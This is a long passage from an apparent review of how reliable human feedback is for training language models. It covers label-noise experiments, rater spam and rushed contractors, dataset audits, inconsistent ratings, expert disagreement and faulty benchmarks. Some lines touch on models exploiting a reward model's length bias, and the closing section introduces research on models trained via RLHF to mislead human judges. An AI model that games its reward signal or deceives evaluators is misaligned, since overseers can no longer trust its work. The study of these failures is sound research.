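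Replacing human raters with several AI judges doesn't guarantee independent mistakes either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when language models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, even though at least one model was right on 98% of the questions.

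### Wu's corrupted labels

Wu tested how much random error a reward model can tolerate. He made five versions of HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs, by swapping the preferred and rejected outputs in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs, chosen at random. He then trained two kinds of reward model on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

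Swapping a share s of the labels at random has the same effect as having raters guess on a share 2s of the pairs, since half of guesses are right. The labels contain no information when half of them are swapped.

For the smaller reward model, the average gap between the rewards of preferred and rejected outputs halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped. For the larger one, it halved at 32.6%. The simple model above predicts that small gaps will halve at 25% and larger ones sooner, so it matches the rough size of the effect but not the difference between the two reward models. Accuracy on the test pairs dropped by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and 4.5 points with 30%, but by 17.4 points with 50%, where it reached chance.

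Wu considers this alarming because a laboratory that monitors only accuracy wouldn't notice that it had lost much of its signal. That warning about the metric is fair, but the result is also expected if random error shrinks rewards without reversing them, and a laboratory can partly compensate for the smaller gaps by optimizing harder. The damage to close pairs is more worrying. With 10% of labels swapped, the reward model already reversed 11% of the preferences of the model trained on the original labels.

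He also tested the reward models by using them to choose answers. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 candidate answers, the reward model selected the one it scored highest, and the reward model trained on the original labels scored that answer. The benefit of selecting answers this way shrank as corruption increased, and at 50% it was no better than picking at random. Yet every corrupted reward model gave its selected answers higher scores as the number of candidates grew. The model used for the final scoring was also trained on HH-RLHF, whose original labels matched researchers' judgements only about 63% of the time, so the test measures how far corruption moves a reward model from its original preferences, not whether the answers got worse.

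Two of the findings suggest that random label errors can do harm even in a large dataset, because they can lead to systematic errors in the rewards. Reward models relied more on length as the labels got worse, and the one trained on pure noise still tended to rank longer answers higher. A reward model with nothing to learn from its labels still ends up with some bias, which a language model trained against it could exploit.

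Wu also found that the damage depends on which labels are wrong. Wu swapped all the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest reward gaps, and separately on the 30% with the smallest. The signal stayed largely intact when the clear-cut pairs were swapped but was nearly destroyed when the close ones were. With the close pairs swapped, the smaller reward model reversed 40% of its preferences, almost as many as with pure noise. This only partly supports the view that concentrated errors are worse than scattered ones at the same rate, because both sets of swaps were concentrated and one did far less harm.

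*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found similar tolerance in a larger reward model, based on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The model stayed competitive when 25% of its labels had random noise, and learned essentially nothing when all of them were random. A systematic shift in the ratings did little harm, which makes sense because if raters are all a bit too generous in the same way, the better output can still get the higher rating.

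### Training under an unreliable supervisor

Wu's corruption was artificial. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) instead used mistakes that a supervisor actually made. In most of their experiments, the supervisor was a small language model that wrote sample answers for a larger model to imitate, then chose between pairs of the larger model's outputs. The tasks included school mathematics problems and database queries, so the researchers could check the results against correct answers.

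The larger models trained to imitate a supervisor's answers became more accurate than the supervisor, though much less accurate than they would have been with correct examples.

Training on the supervisor's comparisons did not help. Ye and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the mathematics experiment with a 2-billion-parameter supervisor and a 7-billion-parameter student, accuracy fell from 35.9% after one round of DPO to 34.1% after four. When they replaced the supervisor's choices with correct ones, DPO improved the student. They attributed the failure to over-optimization. With unreliable comparisons, DPO needed a heavy penalty to stop the student drifting towards the supervisor's mistakes, but that penalty also prevented the large changes needed to undo the errors the student had learned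 through imitation.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to repair the sample answers. They split the samples in half and train a model on each half, and each model writes new answers to the other half's questions. They replace an old answer when the supervisor prefers the new one, changing up to 15% of the dataset per round, and train a fresh model on the result. The dataset improves as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time. In the same mathematics experiment, accuracy went from 36.5% after one round to 38.5% after three and 37.9% after four. So the supervisor's comparisons did contain useful information that DPO was failing to use.

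The researchers also tried three variants of DPO designed for noisy preferences. After four rounds, these scored between 33.9% and 35.3%, about the same as ordinary DPO. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because such methods assume labels are flipped at random, while their supervisor's mistakes were systematic. This is plausible, but they also mention that the sample answers were unreliable, which the variants were not designed to fix. A supervisor that made as many mistakes, but at random, would have been a useful comparison.

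Finally, they repeated the experiment with people. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 sample answers and 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison, and they weren't allowed to look anything up. One worker, asked to explain a random forest (a machine learning method), wrote that it was a forest that doesn't appear on maps. Another worker later replaced this with a model's correct explanation. Over two rounds, label refinement again improved the model more than DPO did. But DPO did help at first, and the results most resembled the simulations with unreliable sample answers and good comparisons. Hurrying seems to have hurt people's writing more than their ability to choose between two answers.

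Ye and colleagues used the time limit to imitate people supervising work that is too hard for them, and they acknowledge that it may do so imperfectly. If hurried workers mostly guess, while people who lack the ability fall for the same convincing mistakes, the human experiment will understate how badly comparisons go wrong on work that people can't judge.

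## How much poor feedback comes from raters who do not try, or are given no chance to?

Ye and colleagues rushed their workers on purpose. Companies that sell human data can rush theirs unintentionally, and some of those workers put in much less effort than they could. Journalists have collected accounts of both problems, but the accounts rarely include how many judgements went wrong. Researchers can count suspicious labels in public datasets, but the datasets don't record why a rater made a choice.

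### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

The clearest reports of raters not trying concern Scale AI, which also supplied some of InstructGPT's raters. In 2025, Inc. magazine obtained internal documents about Bulba Experts, a Scale AI programme for training Google's models. According to Landymore's summary in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, the programme was supposed to employ experts in their fields, but over 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024 it filled up with what the documents call spam: "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

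Former contractors told Inc. that Scale AI often paid spammers because it was nearly impossible to catch them all. Some of those it caught came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location. A former queue manager, who reviewed contributors' work, said the department that assigned workers once "dumped 800 spammers" into the team. Scale AI replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had clear safeguards to remove spam before customers received anything.

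These accounts are good evidence that Scale AI had a spam problem, but we can't tell from them how much spam reached Google. Eight hundred spammers is a large number, but we don't know how many honest workers there were or how much of the spam Scale AI filtered out. Landymore wonders, without giving evidence, whether the spam could explain some of the mistakes in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results.

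Some of the spam may also have come from people who were trying. The work often called for an advanced degree, which many contributors didn't have, and the former queue manager said nobody checked whether they did. A conscientious person without the right degree might well write incorrect information, which Scale AI's definition would count as spam. Scale AI needed to hire someone else for that work, because more pay or more time might not help that person much.

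Copying from a chatbot is a clearer way to avoid effort, but the errors it causes are systematic. If ten raters ask the same chatbot which output is better, the laboratory pays for ten opinions and gets something close to one. It also trains on AI feedback that it believes is human.

It is hard to know how common this is, because the tools for detecting it make mistakes. Scale AI advised supervisors to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a program designed to recognise ChatGPT's writing. Suppose a chatbot wrote 10% of submissions, and a detector catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 12.5% of all submissions, and more than a third of those will be honest work.

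Scale AI seems to have wrongly accused some contractors. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes company documents that Business Insider found open to anyone with the link. Some labelled contractors as "cheating", and others listed contractors as "mistakenly banned". According to Inc., Scale AI also had memos about rejecting or removing contributors from whole countries, including Kenya and Pakistan. That would stop some spammers but also remove careful raters in those countries.

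### Google's raters and the prompts they couldn't skip

The people who rate Gemini, Google's chatbot, say they want to do the job properly but their working conditions make it difficult. Many work for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* summarises interviews that the Guardian published in 2025, in which raters described tight deadlines and guidelines that kept changing. One rater felt pressure to work faster while she was editing answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She imagined someone who had just learned they had the disease sitting in a car and searching for the text she was working on.

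GlobalLogic's raters earned $16 to $21 an hour, according to the Guardian's sources. HR Grapevine (2025), summarising a report in Wired, gives $28 to $32 for "super raters" whom GlobalLogic hired directly and $18 to $22 for those who came through subcontractors. Many of the raters had advanced degrees. The report doesn't compare the two groups' work, so it doesn't show whether higher pay improved quality, and the groups may have differed in ways other than pay.

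Raters made similar complaints about Bard, Gemini's predecessor. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* describes a Bloomberg investigation in which contractors reported reviewing answers very quickly for as little as $14 an hour. Unhappy workers are probably more likely to talk to reporters, but it is unlikely that reporters at several publications all found unusual cases.

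Pressure to hurry is only indirect evidence of bad judgements. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, time limits seemed to harm people's writing more than their choices between two answers. If that holds more generally, hurrying would harm the work of the rater editing advice on chemotherapy more than that of someone choosing between two emails. But she might not have known enough to correct the advice even with a whole afternoon.

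Google appears to have made that problem worse by changing the rules for GlobalLogic's contractors, a change TechCrunch reported in December 2024. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes both versions. Under the old guidelines, raters were to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new ones read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note that the subject wasn't their area. They could skip a prompt only if a lot of information was missing or if it contained harmful content that required a consent form.

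Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* uses cardiology as an example. A rater without medical training may have no idea whether a description of a heart condition is right, and trying harder within the time allowed won't help much. One contractor objected that skipping a task was supposed to improve accuracy by "giving it to someone better".

When managers assign prompts to raters who lack the knowledge to judge them, the raters fail for lack of ability, but management caused the failure. Suppose that raters judge ordinary prompts with 80% accuracy, and that a fifth of prompts require special knowledge. If those prompts go to someone qualified, who gets 85% of them right, overall accuracy is 81%. If they stay with raters who get only 55% of them right, it falls to 75%. The difference comes entirely from how the prompts are assigned, since the raters' effort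 and knowledge are the same in both cases.

Google's defence was that raters comment on style and format as well as content. This is reasonable, but whether the rule does harm depends on how Google uses the notes. If Google takes them into account, it can treat a layperson's rating as evidence of an answer's clarity but not of its medical accuracy. If it averages all the ratings, its scores for medical answers will partly measure how well written they are, and adding more raters wouldn't fix this because they would share the same error.

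Google also told Engadget, and gave the Guardian a similar answer, that individual ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but in aggregate help measure how well its systems work. If that is right, these raters mainly provide evaluation, not training data, though their evaluations can still influence training if Google uses them to decide which changes to keep. According to HR Grapevine, the raters also edited and rewrote answers to make them more reliable, which suggests they did more than evaluate.

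Some of the work was upsetting as well as rushed. Rachel Sawyer, whom Google's contractor hired as a generalist rater, told the Guardian that she had to work with distressing content without warning, and that her job description had never mentioned content moderation. Distress might make raters tired and careless. It might also change which answers they like, for instance by making emotionally intense language more appealing. That would be more worrying, because if raters in similar conditions shifted in the same direction, the reward model would learn the shift as a preference. So far this is only a hypothesis, and complaints about distressing work are not evidence for it.

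### Mistakes in Anthropic's public dataset

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) tried to find out what was wrong with the labels in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Wu later corrupted, in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* They first scored its pairs with eight highly ranked reward models. All eight models agreed with the human label on 37% of the pairs, one to three agreed on 19%, and none agreed on 7%. They therefore say that over a quarter of the dataset shows signs of unreliability.

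That figure is not an error rate, because the reward models also learned from preference data and have their own biases. Yeh and colleagues also checked labels by hand, which is more informative. They grouped the pairs by how many reward models agreed with the label, took 40 pairs from each of the four groups, and had three people judge every pair and explain why. Unlike the original raters, these people could answer "both are good" or "both are bad".

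The researchers then looked for the causes of three kinds of problem. In the first, all eight reward models and at least two of the three people disagreed with the original label. In the second, at least two of the people thought both responses were bad. In the third, the people disagreed with each other.

| Cause | Original label rejected | Both responses bad | People disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
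| Clear mistake by the original rater | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Question is a matter of taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| People used different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| People set different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both responses wrong or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Many of the clear mistakes probably came from low effort. In one case, a user agreed that board games were a great idea for a date and asked for other activities. The original rater preferred a response that suggested board games again to one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together. Avoiding that mistake takes no special knowledge. In another case, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the rater chose the advice to talk to the dog and let it explain what it needed. The rater may not have been reading, or may have enjoyed the joke.

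The 64% comes from a group that makes up only 7% of the dataset. The percentages in that column are consistent with 21 mistakes among 33 pairs, out of the 40 the researchers sampled from the group with no agreement. Clear mistakes in this group would therefore make up roughly 4% of all the labels. There must be more mistakes in the rest of the dataset, where some of the reward models happened to agree with a careless rater. But Anthropic's researchers agreed with raters only about 63% of the time, and a 4% rate of obvious mistakes explains very little of that disagreement.

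The other causes have more to do with the task than with the rater. If both responses explain how to cheat in an exam, even a careful rater has almost no basis for choosing the less harmful one. Adding a "both are bad" button, as Yeh and colleagues recommend, would help more than hiring better people. Clearer instructions would also help. When one response answers a question directly and the other asks the user for more information, raters can reasonably disagree about which is more helpful if nobody has told them which approach to prefer.

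The list of causes doesn't include difficulty, but the study was unlikely to detect it. The three people could miss the same mistakes as the original rater if they lacked the knowledge to spot them, such as an error that only a pharmacologist would notice. The questions were also fairly easy, such as which breed of dog is the smallest. We can therefore infer little from the study about how often people misjudge the much more capable models of 2026 because the task is too hard.

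Yeh and colleagues also tested whether the bad labels mattered. They reversed the labels that all eight reward models rejected and removed the harmlessness pairs where only one to three agreed with the label. They then trained one copy of Meta's Llama 3 8B on the cleaned data and another on the original data. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the answers from the copy trained on cleaned data as good or better on 77 of 100 prompts. This is encouraging, but AI models both cleaned the data and judged the results, so some of the improvement may reflect shared preferences.

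### Ratings with no preference behind them

A rater may also choose badly because they have no preference to report. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when a survey repeated a political question months later. He called such responses non-attitudes. People often answer because someone has asked, and saying "I don't know" can feel unhelpful or embarrassing. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that much of RLHF has the same problem, particularly when raters judge questions about values. They accept that raters usually have real preferences when one response is clearly better.

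Non-attitudes, where people answer without having a real opinion, differ from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. A rater who sees a neutral answer about a controversial musician may sincerely find it balanced one day and evasive another. Asking that rater to try harder may only produce a longer explanation of their first reaction.

Ghafouri and colleagues checked how consistently people scored similar items in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. This was true of 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

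These figures probably overstate the problem. The researchers chose 15 points because it was about one standard deviation of the change in a rater's scores. If those changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, the scores in about a third of pairs will differ by more than one standard deviation, however small it is. Also, in four of the seven PluriHarms pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a rater who scored them differently may have been right.

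The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. A person's two scores differed by 15 points or less in 71% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. In the most extreme case, someone gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a preference that changed with the wording. But the second request sounds like ordinary engineering to someone who doesn't know why reactors shut down automatically, so this could be a failure of ability.

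PRISM provides a stricter test because some people scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. The researchers examined 44 cases in which those scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine preference that was still forming. In one of the artefacts, the response merely repeated the prompt, and the same person scored it 47 one time and 1 another. The researchers took the 47 as a sign that this person hadn't read the response carefully.

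One rater gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude because there is so little in a greeting to have a preference about, but a bored rater moving the slider without reading would produce the same scores. Their classification depends heavily on the content, and they counted every inconsistent score for generic content as a non-attitude. That is a reasonable guess about what raters were thinking, but it can't rule out low effort.

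They reply that the inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks and judged clear cases consistently. They add that the inconsistencies varied with wording and type of content, while raters' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the difference between people. A few identifiable bad raters are therefore unlikely to be responsible. But this evidence is less persuasive against ordinary lapses of attention, because someone can pass an obvious check and still skim a dull item ten minutes later.

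In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. If inconsistency added only random error, the errors would tend to cancel out rather than push scores in one direction. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistent raters make the combined judgement too permissive.

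The relationship between consistency and harsh scores could also come partly from the limits of the scale. Someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent and also as harsh as possible, while someone who gives many scores between 30 and 70 has more room to vary in both directions. A filter for consistency would even keep a lazy rater who always clicks the same end of the scale and remove a thoughtful one who changed their mind.

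A changed verdict also isn't necessarily a corrected one, because nobody has established the right harm score for these prompts. Removing any large group of raters can change a close vote. If 55 of 100 raters call a prompt harmful, for example, removing half of the raters at random reverses the majority about 12% of the time. The 18.6% figure shows that the choice of raters can matter a great deal for safety data, but not that the filtered answers are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say the effect of filtering on reward models is still an open question.

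### Fifty people and their swapped choices

Wu tested whether people notice when their choice is switched. He recruited 50 workers through Prolific, a site for finding research participants, and asked each to choose the better response in 20 pairs of short responses from the HH-RLHF dataset. They sometimes had to explain their choice. On four trials, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

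People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an explanation of why the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then showed a response claiming that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it for being "specific and accurate". Psychologists call this choice blindness. They first demonstrated it in experiments with photographs of faces, where people failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time.

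People who missed a swap weren't making less effort than usual. Their explanations were about as long as on ordinary trials and took about as much time to write. But their usual effort may have been low. Explanations such as "Good response. I like it" show little thought, and 35.5% of the explanations were so vague that they could have applied to either response.

The explanations also contain evidence of real preferences. When participants missed the swap and gave an explanation specific enough to trace, they more often described the response they had originally chosen (34.5% of swapped trials) than the substitute on the screen (21%). Many seem to have remembered what they liked and written about that, without looking closely at the new page.

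Some participants may have noticed the swaps and said nothing. Eleven people objected to at least one swap, and another nine never objected but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Participants needed an approval rating of at least 95% to take part, so they had some reason to avoid arguing with the person who would approve their work. They may also have assumed that the website had made a mistake. Wu replies that whether they noticed makes no difference to a company that collects only the labels, because a worker who stays silent doesn't correct anything.

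That reply is right about a company whose software swaps labels, but there is no reason to think that companies routinely do this. In Wu's experiment, people made their choices before the swap, so if the website had saved those choices, nothing on the next page would have affected the labels. Failing to notice the swap shows that people don't monitor their earlier choices closely, but it doesn't show that they chose carelessly or would choose differently if asked again.

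Wu's participants agreed with the original labels in HH-RLHF only 56.1% of the time, barely better than chance. If both groups were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each would have picked the better response about 67% of the time. The low agreement could reflect low effort in either group, or many pairs in which neither response was much better than the other. Wu suggests measuring test-retest consistency by showing people the same pair again and seeing whether they repeat their choice. That test would also have to vary how carefully people read, because someone who skims and someone who doesn't care which response is better can both change their minds.

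## Where do raters who try hard still fail?

When people have plenty of time, can look things up and earn more for right answers, low effort is unlikely to explain their mistakes. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) set these conditions for *GPQA*, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a doctorate in the subject, or working towards one, wrote the questions. Other experts in the same subject tried to answer them, as did skilled non-experts, who were experts in a different subject. The non-experts could search the web and spent an average of more than half an hour on each question.

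The non-experts got 34% right, only slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Someone who knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest would have done equally well. The experts got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Roughly a quarter of the experts' errors were therefore slips, which more care might have prevented. It is hard to explain the non-experts' errors that way, because they had the time and a reason to try.

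But Rein and colleagues wanted questions that non-experts would get wrong, and rewarded the writers for producing them. We therefore can't infer much from the 34% about how non-experts would do on the questions people usually ask a chatbot. Answering a question is also a different task from judging an answer. A rater who sees two worked solutions may spot a contradiction in one or be misled by the more fluent one, and GPQA doesn't measure how often either happens.

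When GPQA appeared, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39%, a little above the non-experts. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model outscored experts with doctorates on a subset of the questions, and the best models now outscore both groups. On questions like these, a non-expert who overrules the model will usually be wrong.

### Crowd workers and professional translators

Translation allows a more direct comparison, because people with different training can score the same outputs. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) collected scores for ten sets of English–German translations and ten of Chinese–English. Most sets came from machine translation systems and the rest from people. Crowd workers and professional translators used the same scale, from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

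The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation in both language pairs, but the crowd workers did not. For Chinese–English, the crowd workers ranked a machine system first, with an average score of 5.11, and one of the two human translations seventh, with 5.03. The professionals gave that human translation 4.29 and the best machine system 4.03.

The crowd workers also barely distinguished between good and bad systems. Their averages for the ten English–German sets ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. The crowd's averages were close to the top of the scale, whereas random clicking would have pulled them towards the middle. The workers may have missed errors that the professionals noticed, or they may have given most sentences a 5 without reading closely. Earlier research cited by Freitag and colleagues supports the first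 explanation. It found that crowd workers lacked knowledge of translation and were more accepting of subtle errors.

Linguists produced one of the English–German translations by rewording an existing translation as much as they could, so it was accurate but far from literal. The professionals ranked it third, behind the other two human translations, while the crowd workers ranked it fifth, behind two machine systems as well. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. If so, the error is systematic, and a translation system trained on those scores would learn to translate word for word.

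The comparison wasn't a controlled test of ability, however. Each sentence got one crowd rating but three professional ratings, so the crowd's averages were noisier, and some of the differences in its ranking are tiny. Freitag and colleagues don't report how long either group spent, and the professionals may have taken more care because translation is their job. Expertise also didn't guarantee a good ranking. The organisers of the annual competition that produced these translations had used a mix of researchers and translators to score the English–German ones, and officially ranked the reworded translation last. Those raters used a different scale and covered less than half of the sentences on average, so the method of collecting judgements probably mattered as well as who made them.

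### Can doctors and teachers correct the latest models?

If average raters reach their limit first, experts might reach theirs later. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) contains some evidence of this. It tests models on realistic health conversations, using criteria that physicians wrote for each one. OpenAI also asked physicians to write the best response they could, and gave some of them models' responses to work from. These physicians improved on the responses of models from September 2024 but, on average, not on those of models from April 2025.

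This looks like a limit on ability, since physicians know the subject and had a good draft to start from, but the scoring method may also have lowered their scores. A language model checked each response against the criteria, so a response that covers many of them can get a high score even if a physician would sensibly cut half of it. Most physicians also have little practice writing long chat messages, and those who can't improve a response may still be able to judge it.

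In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested people's judgement of AI output more directly by planting errors in it. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos for a particular kind of student, on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos on ten such qualities, from 1 to 5. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, and said how far they agreed with each score. The researchers warned them that the system could be wrong but didn't tell them that 34 of the scores were planted errors, each at least two points from EduPanel's real score. The researchers excluded eight of these as invalid, leaving 26 for analysis.

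The raters disagreed with only 44% of the planted errors, but they did much better than guessing, since they disagreed with just 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. On a five-point scale, a four-point error means giving the lowest score to something that deserved the highest, or the reverse.

The expert raters could have caught all 26 remaining planted errors by watching the videos carefully, because Dong and colleagues had removed any that required outside knowledge to detect. The misses therefore don't show that experts can't catch AI errors. The raters had 120 scores to check, and some may have got tired or stopped checking closely, but the researchers don't report how long they spent on each score. The 44% also depends on the cutoff, because the researchers counted an error as caught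 only if a rater's agreement was 1 or 2 out of 5, and a doubtful 3 counted as a miss. Raters could also reasonably disagree about some of the qualities, such as whether an explanation suits a beginner.

Another failure in the same study looks much more like a lack of ability. One video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, said that DNA replicates in a stage called prophase I. It replicates before the division begins. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first scored the video, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge. EduPanel caught the error. But Dong and colleagues had recruited these raters for their teaching experience, and don't say that any of them had studied biology. On a question about meiosis, most were probably average raters, and a biologist might have caught the error.

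### Experts who disagree with each other

When no answer key exists, researchers often judge how reliable experts are by how often they agree with each other. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to compare AI-written legal work such as case summaries and draft clauses. The researchers had instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" versions of each piece. The lawyers picked the version that was meant to be better 66.9% of the time. They agreed 66.2% of the time with the majority of the other lawyers who compared the same two levels of quality.

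That seems low for experienced lawyers, but Yang and colleagues deliberately made the differences in quality small. They had tried other methods, including some that let a language model tell the versions apart up to 90% of the time, and chose a harder one. The lawyers also usually saw different versions of the documents, so some may have disagreed because they had read different things. And the version written under the "excellent" instructions may not always have been better.

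The lawyers' effort is harder to defend. They spent a median of 1.92 minutes on each comparison, although they could take up to 20. Three comparisons shared the same three documents, so a lawyer could judge the later pairs faster, but this still leaves about six minutes for three pieces of legal work. Length also seems to have influenced them a great deal. The better versions tended to be longer, so the researchers regenerated the worse versions to be the longer ones and asked some of the lawyers to compare the pairs again. The researchers estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length, assuming that being longer helps as much as being shorter hurts. On that assumption, the lawyers would have picked the better version only about 56% of the time without help from length.

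Some of this preference for length may be legitimate, because a more thorough legal analysis often has to be longer. But a lawyer who skims and picks the longer document is using the same shortcut as a careless crowd worker, so the lawyer's expertise adds little.

When Yang and colleagues combined the lawyers' choices for each task, the rankings closely matched the intended order, with an average correlation of 0.908 (1 would be a perfect match). Many of the individual mistakes were therefore close to random and cancelled out. But a shared preference for length would not cancel out, and here it would have pushed the rankings towards the intended order.

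In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 people with professional experience in European business judged six models' responses to 413 detailed business problems, such as planning a decision that a German works council must be consulted about. Each problem took an evaluator around five hours. For every problem, two evaluators independently scored the responses and then ranked them by preference.

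The correlation between the two evaluators' rankings was 0.34, measured by Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, this means the evaluators agreed on which of two responses was better about 67% of the time. When the rankings came from a checklist of points that each response should cover, the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.43, or agreement on about 72% of pairs.

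Business experts who spent hours on six responses agreed about as often as lawyers who spent minutes on three documents, and no more often than InstructGPT's raters. The tasks and measures were too different to conclude that time makes no difference, but the result suggests that careful experts won't automatically reach the same judgement.

The expert evaluators apparently recognised a large difference in quality, even though they often disagreed about smaller ones. On 33 of the problems, they also judged an answer by a human expert without knowing who had written it, and ranked it first 74% of the time. By the researchers' standard, the human answers solved 92.4% of these problems, while the best model solved 56.9% of the full set. Arnal and colleagues also found that a language model's rankings correlated better with individual evaluators' rankings than those evaluators' rankings did with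 each other. That could happen if the evaluators shared a standard and each added their own errors or preferences.

But the comparison favoured the human answers in two ways. The people who wrote them had also written the problems and checklists, so they already knew which points would count. They also had to keep rewriting each problem until a smaller language model satisfied no more than 60% of the checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average. The researchers work for a company, Sovrano AI. They paid evaluators a stipend based on early-career salaries, so "expert" may overstate some evaluators' experience.

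Evaluators' rankings were much more consistent with their own scores and checklists, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.77. But each expert filled in all three for the same responses, and someone who liked a response would tend to be generous throughout. The correlations therefore aren't evidence of test-retest consistency and don't prove that each expert had stable preferences.

Professional translators don't agree perfectly either, even when they mark each error separately. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that their agreement in the study by Freitag and colleagues was 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English, and that simpler scoring methods do worse. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking needed 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. The disagreement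 is manageable if it is random.

Careful raters can still fail when the task's categories are unclear. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) had two people decide whether later astronomy papers had answered, partly addressed or ignored a research question. Their agreement over 90 items had a kappa of 0.17, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mao describes both people as careful and blames the categories. Two people can understand the same paper and still disagree about whether it "substantially" answers a question. More effort wouldn't settle where to draw that line, but clearer instructions might.

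### Mistakes in tests that experts made

Tests with fixed answers avoid these disagreements only if the answers are right. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems, each with automatic tests for checking whether a solution works. OpenAI created it in 2024 by paying professional software developers to review problems from an older collection, with three developers per problem, and remove the unfair ones.

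In February 2026, OpenAI reported on an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models had often failed to solve them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the problems outside the audit, because those weren't selected for difficulty, but even 16% is a lot for a set meant to exclude such problems.

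FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that professional mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI, had even more errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems.

The people who made these tests knew their subjects, but checking a test for fairness is a separate skill. A developer who has just read the official solution has to imagine other correct solutions and notice if the test rejects any of them. For example, a test might require a particular function name that the problem never mentions. A developer could miss this through haste, or could check carefully and still miss it because the official name looked like the obvious choice.

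Models have since made some of these errors easier to find. When a strong model keeps failing a problem, a reviewer has reason to recheck it and compare the model's solution with the official one. If the reviewer then finds the fault, people were able to detect it, and the first group needed more time or a better idea of where to look. This is encouraging for laboratories that can afford a second check. But the same errors can occur in gold items, the items with known answers that companies use to measure raters' accuracy. If the recorded answer is wrong, the most careful raters will seem to be the least accurate.

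### Models trained to be convincing

The experts in these studies mostly judged outputs from models that hadn't been trained to fool them. Part of Casper and colleagues' argument about raters' ability was that RLHF could produce misleading outputs by rewarding whatever wins approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by asking people to judge a model's work from before and after RLHF training.

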